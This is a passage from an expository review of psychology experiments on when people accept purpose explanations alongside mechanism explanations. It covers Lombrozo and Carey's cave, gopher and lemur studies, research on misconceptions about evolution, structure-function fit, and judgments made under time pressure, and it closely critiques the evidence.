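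The lack of an effect is also less certain than the effect of history, because only 12 students judged each combination of object and history. The experiment could easily have missed a modest preference for explaining artifacts by their purposes.

### A possible trace of competition

Students also rated each answer they accepted from 1 ("not at all satisfying") to 7 ("very satisfying"). The mechanism explanation averaged 5.28 in the design stories, 5.27 in the unintended stories and 6.14 in the accident stories. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that it was rated highest in the accident stories because no other reasonable answer competed with it.

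If they are right, a good purpose explanation can make a mechanism explanation less satisfying, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

The evidence for this is weak. The difference among the three averages was only marginally significant (p < 0.06). The mechanism explanation for accidents also included the word "accidentally", so it contained more information than "Because Sally enlarged them", and students may have liked it better for that reason.

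It is also possible that the mechanism explanation was competing with the answer about what Sally wanted, rather than with the purpose explanation. Far fewer students accepted the purpose explanation in the unintended stories than in the design stories. If the two explanations were competing, the mechanism explanation should have been more satisfying in the unintended stories, but it wasn't. The answer about what Sally wanted fits the pattern better, because students accepted it about equally often in the design and unintended stories and rarely after accidents.

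### Did students miss the connection?

On Wright's analysis, the unintended stories should support a purpose explanation as well as the design stories do, or if anything better. In the design version, Sally enlarges the caves because of a belief about echoes, whereas in the unintended version the echoes themselves attract the tourists. But only half of the students accepted the purpose explanation.

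The unintended stories are fairly complicated, so some students might not have noticed that the effect mattered. Experiment 2 tested this with 32 students, who each read two unintended stories. One was about Fred, this time a genetic engineer who sells weed-eating gophers. His customers prefer gophers with pointy claws because the claws damage the roots of weeds. Fred doesn't know the reason, but he sees that gophers with pointy claws sell, so he gives all his gophers pointy claws.

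After judging the explanations, students marked statements as true or false. One statement was that Fred probably wouldn't have given all his gophers pointy claws if such claws didn't damage roots. Across the two stories, students marked this kind of statement true 81 percent of the time but accepted the purpose explanation only 53 percent of the time. Even when they rejected the purpose explanation, they agreed 70 percent of the time that the effect had made a difference.

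These percentages imply that students who recognized the effect's role accepted the purpose explanation about 60 percent of the time, still far below the 86 percent for design stories. Misunderstanding therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap between design and unintended stories.

A second result supports the same conclusion. The true-or-false statements about the first story drew attention to the role of the effect, so students who had overlooked it should have been more likely to accept the purpose explanation of the second story. But acceptance was 56 percent for the first story and 50 percent for the second, and 28 of the 32 students gave the same verdict both times. This consistency also suggests that the roughly even split reflected differences of opinion rather than everyone guessing.

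Lombrozo and Carey concluded that people accept a purpose explanation only if the effect helped to bring the feature about, but that this is not enough for everyone. The evidence that it is required comes mainly from the accident stories. In Experiment 2, students who accepted the purpose explanation were somewhat more likely than those who did not to say that the effect had mattered (90 percent compared with 70 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant for either story.

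A cause can make a difference and still seem like a poor explanation, as the oxygen does in Nettle's burning house. Later experiments by Lombrozo and Carey suggest that the unintended stories lack generality, because few people are familiar with sellers who copy a popular feature without knowing why it is popular.

### How well the results hold up

*Teleological Explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2003) also reports the figures of 86, 50 and 17 percent, but it is an earlier, short report of the same experiment with the same number of undergraduates, so it should not count as a replication.

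The unintended stories do have several repeats in the 2006 paper, with different groups of students:

| Experiment | Students | Purpose | Mechanism | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 50% | 92% | 42–50% |
| 2 (two stories each) | 32 | 53% | 95% | 48–53% |
| 4 (group that read one story) | 36 | 58% | 75% | 33–58% |
| 5 | 36 | 72% | 97% | 69–72% |

People accepted the purpose explanation most often in Experiment 5, but not significantly more often than in the other experiments. Probably between about half and three quarters of students like these accept a purpose explanation in the unintended case, and most of those who do also accept the mechanism explanation. The low figure for accidents also has some support, since only 3 of 18 people in a control group for Experiment 4 accepted the purpose explanation of an accident. The paper reports no repeat of the design stories, so the 86 percent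 comes from one group of 36 people.

Nearly all of these participants were students at Harvard or attending its summer school, and the same two researchers ran all the experiments. Joo and colleagues provide the best independent support, with a much larger and more varied sample. Lombrozo and Carey's wording, "Because larger caves produce audible echoes", sounds like a claim about causes, so it may have encouraged students to think about history. Joo and colleagues used "so that" instead, and people still preferred the purpose that had shaped the object. But all of their artifacts had a designer, and they did not ask about mechanisms, so their results don't show how people judge the unintended case or whether they accept both explanations.

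The design stories also come close to stating the purpose explanation. A student who had read that Sally enlarged the caves "so that they produce louder echoes" could accept the purpose explanation just by recognizing it. So 86 percent probably overestimates how often people would accept a purpose explanation for a designed feature if they had to work out the purpose themselves.

For the question of compatibility, the biggest limitation is that the mechanism explanations all cite something a person did: Sally enlarged the caves, Fred sharpened the spades, Carl dyed the hats. None describes how the parts of the object work, or gives a physical cause without mentioning the person. Someone told "because Sally enlarged them" might well ask why she did, and in the design stories she did it for the echoes. The two explanations are consecutive steps in a familiar kind of story, so it would be strange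 to see a conflict between them.

A harder test would use a mechanism explanation that doesn't mention anyone. In one of the design stories, Sally engineers cats with large ears so that they can hear mice from farther away. Students could have read that the cats' ears are large because a certain gene keeps the cartilage growing for longer. That is much more like the explanation about the fawn's genes, and it seems complete without mentioning what Sally wanted or what large ears are good for. If 86 percent of students still accepted the purpose explanation alongside it, that would be much stronger evidence that purpose and mechanism explanations are compatible when the purpose helped to bring the feature about.

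## Can selection without a designer support a purpose explanation?

When Sally had copied her visitors' favorite caves without knowing why they were popular, only about half of the students accepted that her caves are large because large caves echo. Most students who rejected explanations like this one still agreed that the effect, such as the echo, had made a difference. In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey considered two accounts of what was missing.

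According to the *intention account*, some people accept a purpose explanation only if someone meant the feature to have the effect. Sally never meant the caves to echo, so these people wouldn't accept the echoes as an explanation of the caves' size.

On the *generality account*, people can accept a purpose explanation without an intention, but only if the process fits a familiar, predictable pattern. If large caves echo and the owner knows that visitors like echoes, it is easy to predict that she will enlarge her caves. When Sally doesn't know what visitors like, predicting what she will do also requires knowing that her visitors are choosy about caves and that she copies whatever is popular.

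The cave stories don't distinguish between these accounts because the design version has both an intention and a familiar process, and the unintended version has neither. A better test would use a familiar process with no intention behind it, and natural selection is the obvious candidate.

### Lemurs with large eyes

In Experiment 3, 36 students from Harvard and other selective universities each read one story. One pair of stories was about the purple-frocked lemur, an invented nocturnal primate that eats bugs.

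- *Breeding.* Anthropologists worry that the lemurs will die out because they are bad at catching bugs in dim light. Bigger eyes are more sensitive, so the anthropologists breed the lemurs with the largest eyes. After several generations, the lemurs have very large eyes.
- *Natural selection.* The anthropologists only study the lemurs. They find that lemurs with bigger eyes were better at catching bugs, so they lived longer and had more offspring. As a result, today's lemurs have very large eyes.

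The other pairs were about a fish whose dark blue color camouflages it and a bird that uses its sharp beak to peck at worms.

For the lemurs, the purpose explanation was that large eyes are better for catching bugs. The mechanism explanation was that lemurs with bigger eyes produced more offspring over several generations. Students could also accept that the anthropologists wanted the lemurs to have large eyes, or that the lemurs themselves wanted them.

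If some people require an intention, more students should accept the purpose explanation after breeding than after natural selection. If acceptance depends on generality instead, it should be high for both, because both processes are familiar. The last row of the table comes from applying the limits on overlap.

| Explanation accepted | Breeding | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | 94% |
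| Mechanism | 67% | 94% |
| People wanted the feature | 100% | 0% |
| The animals wanted the feature | 0% | 0% |
| Both purpose and mechanism | 44–67% | 89–94% |

Acceptance of the purpose explanation was high in both groups, as the generality account predicts. It was higher for natural selection, but not significantly. Each group had only 18 students, so breeding might still have a small advantage in the wider population. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 points in favor of breeding to 40 points in favor of natural selection. But in Experiment 1, the gap between the design and unintended stories was 36 points in favor of design. If the missing intention had caused that gap, breeding should have had a similar advantage here.

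The natural selection group also gives strong evidence that students accepted both explanations. One student rejected the purpose explanation and one rejected the mechanism explanation, so at least 16 of the 18 (89 percent) accepted both. In the breeding group, 4 students rejected the purpose explanation and 6 the mechanism explanation, so at least 8 of the 18 (44 percent) accepted both.

The 44 percent probably reflects the wording of the mechanism explanation more than any conflict. The natural selection story stated that lemurs with bigger eyes had more offspring, while the breeding story left readers to work this out. The mechanism explanation also left out the anthropologists who chose which lemurs would breed, so it may have seemed an odd answer. Even the students who accepted it after the breeding story found it less satisfying (3.58 out of 7, compared with 5.06 after natural selection).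 If accepting the purpose had led students to reject the mechanism, this should have happened at least as often in the natural selection group, where more students accepted the purpose.

Some students may not have understood selective breeding either. Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, tested 42 high school and college students and three biologists. He told them that people had turned a wild grass into corn, then asked them to rank six factors by importance. Three bear on breeding, such as which kernels people preferred to plant. The other three, sunlight, soil and rainfall, affect only how individual plants grow. 31 percent ranked all three breeding factors above the others, and 20 percent ranked all three below them.

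The lemur experiment shares a weakness with the cave stories. "Lemurs with bigger eyes produced more offspring" makes a listener wonder why, and the answer is that they caught more bugs. So the 89 percent shows that people readily combine a purpose with a history of selection, but not how they would respond to an explanation of how genes make a lemur's eyes grow.

### Making an odd process familiar

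Unlike the story of Sally's renovations, the natural selection story has no ignorant owner between the useful effect and the result. Lombrozo and Carey also acknowledged that students may simply have heard purpose explanations of evolved features before. Their Experiment 4 avoids both problems by keeping the ignorant seller and changing only how predictable he seems.

The 72 participants came from Harvard's summer community. Half read one unintended story, such as the one about Fred's gophers with pointy claws. The other half first read two more stories about the same seller. In Fred's two additional stories, customers prefer gophers with big appetites, because these gophers eat more weeds, and gophers with large noses, because these can tell weeds from other plants by scent. Both times, Fred notices what sells and copies it without knowing why it sells.

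People who read one story accepted the purpose explanation for the claws or other final feature 58 percent of the time, and people who read three accepted it 81 percent of the time. The higher rate is close to the 86 percent for the design stories in Experiment 1, although Fred still did not know what the claws were good for.

Reading about three useful features might just have made people think more about usefulness. To check this, the researchers gave another 18 people three accident stories in a row. Three of them accepted the purpose explanation, compared with 3 of the 12 people who had judged the same stories in Experiment 1. The samples were too small to rule out a modest increase, but acceptance was no higher. Repetition seems to increase acceptance only when the effect helped produce the feature.

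The size of the effect is less certain. In Experiment 5, 72 percent of students accepted the purpose explanation after a single unintended story, which isn't far below 81 percent. The one-story group in Experiment 4 was also unusual. Only 75 percent accepted the mechanism explanation, compared with 92 to 97 percent for unintended stories in the other experiments, and Lombrozo and Carey couldn't explain why. Perhaps that group was reluctant to accept any explanation, although 58 percent accepted the purpose explanation, slightly more than in Experiments 1 and 2.

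Among people who read three stories, 97 percent accepted the mechanism explanation, so at least 78 percent accepted both explanations. In the one-story group, at least 33 percent accepted both. Acceptance of each explanation was higher in the three-story group, whereas if the two had been competing, a more convincing purpose should have reduced acceptance of the mechanism. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that the repeated stories made every cause in them look more general.

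Experiment 5 tested whether generality could also explain why people disagree about the same story. Each of the 36 students read one unintended story, such as one in which Carl makes glow-in-the-dark hats because bright hats sell, unaware that joggers buy them to be visible to drivers. After judging the explanations, the students rated the plausibility of a similar story. For the hat story, the similar one was that Carl stocks introductory yoga books because they sell well, not knowing that joggers buy them for ideas about stretching.

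The 26 students who had accepted the purpose explanation rated the new story's plausibility at 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the 10 who had rejected the explanation rated it at 5.50. Among those who had accepted the explanation, the more satisfying they found it, the more plausible they found the new story (a correlation of 0.40). Their satisfaction with the other explanations showed no such relationship.

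This is fairly weak support. The difference in plausibility was significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that a particular group will score higher. Students who rejected the purpose explanation still found the new story quite plausible, so a bizarre-seeming process can't have been their reason for rejecting it. The evidence for generality comes mostly from the lemurs and the repeated gopher stories.

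### Why would generality matter?

Requiring both a causal role and a familiar process looks a bit arbitrary, and Lombrozo and Carey admitted that they arrived at the pair after seeing their results. To explain why people care about both, they proposed a theory called *Explanation for Export*. According to this theory, explanations serve to pick out information that people can apply ("export") to new cases, to predict or change what happens.

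The causal requirement comes from wanting to change things. Someone who wants more caves like Sally's needs to know what led to their enlargement, and a benefit that people noticed only afterward doesn't help. The generality requirement comes from wanting to predict. As in Nettle's burning house, oxygen is a poor explanation of a forest fire because it is nearly always present. We usually mention an unattended campfire instead, because campfires are present only in some places, so knowing about them helps us anticipate fires.

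Knowing a trait's effect helps us make some predictions more than others. Knowing that large eyes help lemurs catch bugs in dim light gives us some reason to expect large eyes in other animals that hunt at night. Knowing that pointy claws damage roots doesn't help much in predicting what a seller will do if he doesn't know this himself. But after reading three stories about Fred, we can predict what his next gopher will be like fairly well by asking what would make a gopher better at weeding.

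The theory could also explain why people seem to reserve purposes for certain kinds of things. Artifacts usually come from design, and useful body parts usually come from natural selection, so a purpose explanation of either fits a pattern people know. Caves and rocks have no such pattern, so on this theory people will often reject a purpose explanation of a cave even in the rare case where the effect did help bring the feature about. The kinds of things would then seem to differ more than their histories do.

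Explanation for Export implies that people have a reason to keep both explanations. A breeder who knew the gene for large eyes would know what to alter, while someone who knew that large eyes help an animal catch bugs could predict which other animals are likely to have them. Neither explanation replaces the other. Someone with only one of these tasks might ignore the explanation they don't need without thinking it false.

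The theory fits the experiments well, but Lombrozo and Carey built it to fit them. Apart from the plausibility ratings in Experiment 5, they didn't measure whether people find a purpose explanation better when it helps them predict something.

### Thinking about purposes and ignoring the route

*Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010), a later paper by one of the same researchers, suggests another reason why people might still accept a purpose explanation when they know the mechanism. It starts from a disagreement about what makes something a cause. On *dependence* theories, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Transference* theories require a physical connection between the two events, such as contact or a force passing from one to the other.

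The two usually go together, but her stories separated them. In one, Alice throws a juggling ball at a stereo's "on" button. Bob starts to pull out the power cord, which would keep the music from starting, but Carol stops him by stepping on it. The music depends on both Alice and Carol, but only Alice's ball touches the stereo.

People rated Alice and Carol about equally as causes of the music when both acted deliberately, but rated Alice higher when both acted by accident. So the physical connection mattered more when nobody was pursuing a goal.

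People can want the music without acting for the sake of it, so Lombrozo also tested stories in which the women want the music but their nerves cause what they do. The thought of throwing the ball makes Alice so nervous that she loses hold of it, and it still hits the button. Carol loses her balance and happens to land on the cord. Across these and similar stories about an order for pens, the average rating for people in Carol's position was 3.88 out of 6, compared with 4.59 when they acted normally. Ratings for people in Alice's position barely differed. This suggests that a good purpose explanation matters more than the wish alone, but the change in the gap between the two positions came almost entirely from the pens stories.

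Another experiment, with 192 people, used organisms and artifacts instead of human actions. In one story, a shrimp eats three foods. A chemical in the first makes its skin reflect ultraviolet light. A chemical in the second would neutralize the first chemical, but a chemical in the third prevents this. So the reflection also depends on the third food, which plays the same role as Carol. Some participants also read that the reflection helps shrimp regulate their temperature and that shrimp evolved to eat the first and third foods for this reason. Across the stories, people who read about a function rated causes like the third food higher than people who didn't, but they did not rate causes like the first higher.

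Lombrozo concluded that people who are thinking about purposes pay less attention to the physical route from cause to effect. This makes sense because many routes can lead to the same goal. Romeo can reach Juliet in more than one way, and even an alarm clock can run on batteries when the power fails.

If this is right, people who explain the lemurs' eyes by their purpose should care little about which process produced the eyes, so learning about genes should give them no reason to abandon that explanation. But this is an inference from the results, because Lombrozo's participants rated causes and did not judge a purpose explanation before and after learning a mechanism.

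The results might also support the opposite conclusion. If people attend more to physical connections when they think in terms of mechanisms, hearing about a gene could lead them to think that way and make the purpose seem less relevant. Lombrozo and Gwynne's participants gave fewer purpose explanations after reading examples of mechanism explanations, although the examples had probably changed only what they chose to mention.

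The shrimp experiment also has problems. The added text stated that both foods "result in the reflection", which is nearly the same as calling them causes. Ratings for the first cause already averaged 5.43 out of 6, so only ratings for the other cause had much room to rise. People also correctly answered only 54 percent of the true-or-false questions about the particular shrimp.

Functions had a smaller effect than intentions. Lombrozo's explanation is that a person can respond to an unexpected obstacle, whereas designers and natural selection shape a part in advance. This seems plausible, and it suggests that a purpose without a designer may do less than a person's goal to limit a mechanism's influence on people's judgments.

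### Do people mistake natural selection for design?

Lombrozo and Carey, citing work by the psychologist Margaret Evans, raised a serious objection to their own lemur experiment. Many people misunderstand natural selection, and some may think of it as an intentional process. If the students pictured Nature giving lemurs the eyes they needed, or believed a creator had done so, the experiment still involved an intention.

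None of the students accepted that the lemurs wanted large eyes, so they didn't think that animals get their traits by wishing for them. But the questionnaire had no questions about Nature, God or what the lemurs needed. A student who believed that Nature had designed the eyes could still have rejected every answer about intentions in the questionnaire.

Shtulman provides better evidence about what students get wrong. He distinguished people who understand that selection works on differences between individuals from people who think the whole species gradually changes. In one task, participants shaded rows of moths to show how a population became darker during the nineteenth century. Only 22 percent correctly showed a few dark moths becoming more common with each sample, while 47 percent shaded the moths as if the whole population had darkened together. Across all 30 questions, eight of the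 42 students fell into the group that mostly reasoned correctly.

So misunderstanding was very common, but it mostly wasn't about intention. Shtulman also asked which of four explanations for a basketball team's improvement was most like Darwin's theory:

- More people tried out for the same number of places (selection).
- The returning players grew taller (growth).
- Anyone who plays for more than one season will improve (a force acting on everyone).
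- The players practiced harder (intention).

Only 13 percent chose the intention answer. Over five such questions, students who thought that whole species change picked intention once on average, growth 1.7 times and a force 2.0 times.

Ware and Gelman (2015) describe students' mistakes differently. They write that students typically attribute "design-based mechanisms" to selection, for example by failing to consider variation between individuals. Shtulman found the same error, so the disagreement may be largely about what to call it. A student who ignores variation misunderstands how selection works, but doesn't necessarily believe that anyone designed the result.

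*The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* distinguishes several mistakes that the word "design" can cover. Someone might say giraffes got long necks because they needed them, because they kept trying to reach high leaves, or because Nature transformed them so they could. Only the last explanation involves a designer. Someone who thinks need alone produced the long neck is wrong about the process, but still thinks the neck is long because of what long necks do. A student who thought about the lemurs this way would accept the purpose explanation without imagining a designer.

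Fred's gophers also help answer the objection. Readers are told explicitly that Fred doesn't know what pointy claws are good for, so there is no mysterious process for them to misinterpret. Someone who still thinks an intention is necessary could point to Fred's customers, who do choose the claws for weeding. Natural selection involves no customers, though people may misunderstand it. Explaining all the results by intention would therefore require a different argument for each experiment.

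In *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, Kostas Kampourakis argues that the real problem in students' explanations is design thinking, and that the purpose explanation itself may be fine. Teachers and researchers often treat purpose explanations as a sign that a student has misunderstood evolution. Suppose a population of green and brown beetles becomes entirely brown because birds eat the green ones. It is correct to say that the beetles are brown to conceal themselves, since concealment is why the brown ones survived. The same sentence is wrong if the speaker means that Nature turned them brown, or that they turned brown because they needed to.

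If he is right, researchers can't identify a misconception from the phrase "in order to". *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* gives "Giraffes got long necks so that they can reach high food" as an example of a mistaken explanation, but the sentence could equally be a short version of the correct one. Shtulman similarly notes that Darwin himself used the language of purpose. That language is still a clue, because the students who thought that whole species change used phrases such as "need to", "in order to" and "must" three times as often as those who reasoned correctly.

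Kampourakis suggests that teachers confront design thinking. If organisms have the features they need, why do sharks have gills when dolphins don't? He describes orcas drowning a newborn gray whale by pushing it underwater, which they could not have done if gray whales had gills. Selection can explain the difference, because whales and dolphins descend from land animals with lungs. He acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether this kind of teaching works.

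His argument about the beetles is convincing, and it is what we would expect from Wright's analysis. His claim about what misleads students is harder to assess, because he counts thinking in terms of need as a kind of design thinking, even when the student has no designer in mind. That definition is broad enough to include many of the mistakes Shtulman found. Shtulman's own diagnosis is that students think the members of a species share an inner nature, or "essence", so they overlook the differences that selection works on. After a lesson about gills, students might accept that nobody designed whales but still think that a species changes as a whole.

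Education probably affects the lemur result too. Lombrozo and Carey point out that before Darwin, people knew of few processes in which a useful effect helps produce a feature without anyone intending it. They suspect that most people learn to accept purposes without intentions only through education and exposure to such cases. All the students who read about the lemurs came from selective universities, where nearly everyone has at least heard of natural selection. Among people who haven't, far fewer than 94 percent might accept the purpose explanation.

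## Do people check a feature's history or judge by how well it suits its purpose?

In the experiments on caves, gophers and lemurs, participants read how a feature came about and then judged its purpose. Outside experiments, people rarely know this history. Most people would agree that butterflies have wings for flying, but few could describe how butterflies came to have wings. If a purpose explanation is acceptable only when the purpose helped to bring the feature about, people who don't know the history need some other way to decide whether the explanation is acceptable.

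In *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (2018), Liquin and Lombrozo proposed that people rely on *structure-function fit*, which is how well a feature seems suited to its proposed function. People can judge this fit without knowing the feature's history. Wings obviously suit flying, so "butterflies have wings for flying" sounds right. "Butterflies have wings for thermal regulation" sounds less convincing, whether or not it is the better account of how wings evolved. People easily reject "animals grow fur because they need to smell things" because fur doesn't help with smelling.

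People may accept a purpose explanation because the feature suits the purpose, without considering whether the purpose had anything to do with how the feature arose. This possibility is the main challenge to the view that people care about causal history.

### Caring less about the mechanism

If fit is enough to make an explanation appealing, people should care less about the mechanism once they have heard a function. In Experiment 1, 201 US adults each rated how satisfying one explanation of a feature of an invented animal was, such as the large paws of yugrens. The shortest version attributed the paws to evolution by natural selection, without details. A longer one included the facts that yugrens used to vary in paw size and that those with larger paws were more likely to reproduce. The longest added that paw size is partly heritable, so large paws became more common. At each length, some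 people also read that large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground.

When explanations left out the function, people found the more detailed ones more satisfying. The reported statistics imply that detail accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in these ratings. When explanations included the function, detail accounted for about 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. But explanations with a function averaged nearly 6 out of 7, so extra detail could not raise their ratings much.

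Experiment 2 avoided this problem by asking 178 people to compare two explanations, one more detailed than the other. They answered on a scale from −3 (strongly preferring the less detailed one) to 3 (strongly preferring the more detailed one). Stating a function in both explanations reduced the preference for detail by 1.80 points. Adding a sentence about gradual change in the population instead of a function had no significant effect, so the reduction did not come from extra text alone.

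Hearing what a feature is for seems to make people less interested in how it came about, even when they can't work that out from the function. Liquin and Lombrozo tested whether people who hear that large paws are good for balancing want less detail because they can work out the rest of the evolutionary story themselves. They ran a version with genes, in which the more detailed explanation traced the paws from a gene called YN5 through an enzyme and a protein that nobody could infer from the function. The average preference for detail was still lower with a function (0.02) than without one (0.92), a difference of about half a standard deviation.

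However, people can lose interest in the details of a feature's history and still care whether it is the right kind of history. Liquin and Lombrozo told participants to assume that the explanations were true, and in the main experiments every explanation mentioned natural selection. They also excluded people who did not believe that natural selection explains the origin of animals. Nobody read that the paws were an accident, so participants could have assumed that usefulness had helped to produce them.

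### Preferring explanations that fit

Experiment 3 tested fit more directly. The researchers gave each animal a function that suited its feature well or badly. Tellops, for example, had thick fur either to keep warm or to spot prey in dim light. The 161 participants compared explanations, and those who had read about functions then rated how well each feature suited its function. The better an explanation's fit compared with its rival's, the more people preferred it (a correlation of 0.48).

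Fit predicted these preferences better than five alternatives, including how good it is to have the feature and how important the function is for survival. Its lead over the closest alternative, how good it is to have the feature, is not very secure. When the researchers resampled their data 1,000 times, fit was clearly the better predictor in 66 percent of the samples.

People may also like an explanation first and then rate its fit highly as a result. Experiment 4, with 141 people, makes this a serious possibility. It replaced the features with meaningless phrases such as "dorastic mintels", so participants didn't know what the structure was. Their ratings of fit still correlated with their preferences (0.31). Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that each person imagined a suitable body part, but participants might just as easily have rated the fit to match a preference they already had.

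Experiment 3 is harder to explain away like this, because the relationship remained when the researchers shuffled the fit ratings among people who had judged the same feature and function. So the ratings reflected something about fur and warmth that different people agreed on, as well as each person's own taste in explanations. In Experiment 4, however, shuffling removed the relationship.

### Judging in a hurry

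If people accept purpose explanations by default and reject them only on reflection, they should accept more of them when they have little time. Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked undergraduates to judge one-sentence explanations as good or bad, with or without time pressure. *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* reports that people in a hurry were more likely to accept purpose explanations, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. Time pressure did not increase their mistakes on control statements.

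Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, ran a similar test on participants including physicists, chemists, geologists, humanities professors and college students. With about three seconds per statement, all groups accepted more unwarranted purpose explanations, again without a matching increase in errors on control statements. Rottman et al. (2017) also found the effect in Chinese adults.

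Patients with Alzheimer's disease show a similar pattern. Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) found them more likely than other people to accept explanations such as that water is there so that animals and plants can drink. One interpretation is that education suppresses a childhood preference for purpose explanations without replacing it. But Alzheimer's disease also destroys knowledge, so a patient who has forgotten where rain comes from might still care about history but be unable to check the explanation against it.

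In *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, Roberts, Handley and Polito question the usual inference that people who accept more purpose explanations under time pressure implicitly believe in natural purposes. Liquin and Lombrozo's Experiment 5 gives a reason for caution. They adapted the 2013 test for 171 online participants, giving 77 of them 4.2 seconds per statement and the other 94 no limit. Time pressure multiplied the odds of accepting an unwarranted purpose explanation by about 1.7, but it also made people worse at the control statements to a similar extent, raising their error rate from 10 to 20 percent.

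This means that at least some of the extra acceptance could come from carelessness. It doesn't overturn the earlier results, because Liquin and Lombrozo gave people less practice and no breaks and, unlike the 2013 study, kept those who did badly on control statements.

In *Means to an end*, Davenport and Coley (2025) gave 157 undergraduates nine unwarranted purpose explanations. Those who had to answer within two seconds accepted 5.86 of them on average, while those who had to wait ten seconds accepted 4.52. Random guessing under time pressure can't explain the difference, because it would have produced about half, the same as the people who waited. A habit of answering "true" when rushed could explain it, and Davenport and Coley don't report whether errors on control statements also rose.

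The main question in one study was whether people who readily see purposes also assume that bad outcomes are intentional. In one story, a woman puts what she believes is sugar into a friend's coffee, but it is poison and the friend dies. Before the stories, some participants read a text about appropriate and inappropriate uses of purpose explanations, then wrote some of their own. This was meant to make them think in terms of purposes, but they accepted fewer unwarranted purpose explanations than a control group did (4.66 compared with 5.55). Among people who had to wait before answering, those who had read the text were also less likely to condemn accidents or excuse failed attempts to do harm. Reading the text made no difference among people under time pressure.

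The link with morality was weak overall. In a second study with 134 adults, people who agreed more with unwarranted purpose explanations judged accidental harm somewhat less permissible (a correlation of −0.25), but three similar comparisons showed no link. In the first study, the text had no effect on how well people recognized what the characters had intended. Davenport and Coley concluded that seeing a purpose in something does not require believing that anyone intended it.

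The failed attempt to encourage purpose thinking is more informative. A short text is unlikely to have taught anyone where oxygen or rain comes from. It probably reminded people to ask whether a purpose explanation was appropriate, which suggests they had accepted some other purpose explanations without asking.

### Believing that nature is an agent

Some people consider a thing's history and still accept an unwarranted purpose for it. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe research by Kelemen and Cara DiYanni in which children were more likely to accept that the first thunderstorm occurred to water the earth if they also believed that someone or something had created it. In Kelemen's later studies, adults who believed in a force like Gaia, the idea of the earth as a living being, were similarly more likely to accept explanations such as "water condenses to moisten the air".

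In Experiment 5, too, each additional point of agreement, on a five-point scale, that "Nature is a powerful being" multiplied the odds of accepting an unwarranted purpose explanation by about 1.5. The odds would be about five times as high for someone who strongly agreed as for someone who strongly disagreed. Agreement that God designed living things had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds by about 1.2 per point.

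For people with these beliefs, water condenses because a powerful being wants the air to be moist. According to science, they are wrong about the history, but their explanation meets the requirement that the purpose helped bring the feature about. This favors the view that people care about history. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and the causation could run the other way. Someone impressed by how well rain suits the needs of plants might come to believe in a purposeful Nature.

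### Fit as a clue to history

Liquin and Lombrozo describe a feature's fit with its purpose as a cue that the purpose helped to produce the feature, so they don't think people have to choose between fit and history. For example, wings suit flying very well because flying helped earlier winged animals survive, and such a good match would be unlikely to arise by chance. Someone who sees the match can infer that flying helped to produce the wings, without knowing how.

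Some invented numbers show how this inference can be reasonable and still go wrong. Suppose that 90 percent of features shaped by a given function suit it well, compared with 20 percent of features that the function did not shape. If half of all animal body parts owe their shape to the function people have in mind, then a body part that suits its function well has an 82 percent chance of having been shaped by it:

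0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

If the same is true of only one in a hundred features of rocks and weather, the chance falls to about 4 percent, so an equally good fit is much weaker evidence. People who treat good fit as equally convincing everywhere will therefore be right about most body parts and wrong about most rocks. In Experiment 5, how well fit predicted acceptance did not differ significantly between living and nonliving things.

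Fit can also mislead people when a feature existed before the function it seems to serve. Noses are well suited to holding up glasses, but that is because people designed glasses to sit on noses. Once we remember this, we reject the explanation that noses exist to hold up glasses, although the fit is as good as before.

Fit seems to be a fallible cue, but the evidence that people judge it faster than they check history is poor. If they did, fit should matter most when people are in a hurry, and Experiment 5 found the opposite. Each extra point of fit multiplied the odds of accepting an unwarranted explanation by 1.63 under time pressure and by 2.06 without it. If someone would otherwise accept an explanation half the time, one extra point would raise that to about 62 percent with time pressure and 67 percent without it. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that judging fit may itself take some effort,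 or that hurried answers were more erratic.

### When the fit is good but the history was an accident

These views are easiest to tell apart when a feature suits a function very well but did not arise because of it.

| View | If people don't know the history | If people know it was an accident |
|---|---|---|
| People check the history | Acceptance depends on the history they assume | They reject the purpose |
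| People judge only by fit | They accept the purpose | They accept the purpose |
| Fit is a cue to history | They accept the purpose | They reject the purpose if they think of the history |

The accident stories in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* come close to testing this. Students mostly rejected purpose explanations in these stories, although the feature suited the purpose as well as it did in the design stories. This is strong evidence against the view that people judge only by fit. It doesn't decide between the other two views, because the students had just read the history and had plenty of time to use it.

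Neither that paper nor Liquin and Lombrozo's varied both fit and history. Liquin and Lombrozo say it remains to be studied whether knowing a feature's causes overrides the inference from good fit. A suitable experiment would describe features with good or poor fit and useful or accidental histories, and ask some participants to answer in a hurry. If people use fit as a cue to history, good fit should still raise acceptance a little for features with accidental histories, especially when people have no time to recall what they read. If people only check history, fit should make no difference once they know the history.

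The reverse case would also be useful. A peacock's habit of fanning out its feathers may not look especially well suited to mating, but Liquin and Lombrozo expect that people could still accept "to attract mates" as an explanation if they knew how the ritual had spread.

### Accepting a purpose without checking

This makes it harder to interpret someone's acceptance of both a purpose and a mechanism. Suppose a person agrees that genes gave a fawn its spots and that the spots are for hiding. The person also agrees that trees produce oxygen as a byproduct of photosynthesis and that they produce it so that animals can breathe. An experiment that counts how many people accept both explanations would not distinguish these cases. But the history of the spots supports their purpose explanation, while the person accepts the one about oxygen only because they haven't asked whether animals' breathing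 had anything to do with why trees produce it.

Learning how a feature works may not prompt people to ask how it came about. For example, someone can follow an explanation of how a leaf makes oxygen without wondering how trees came to photosynthesize. If Liquin and Lombrozo are right, having a function in mind may even make people less interested in such details.

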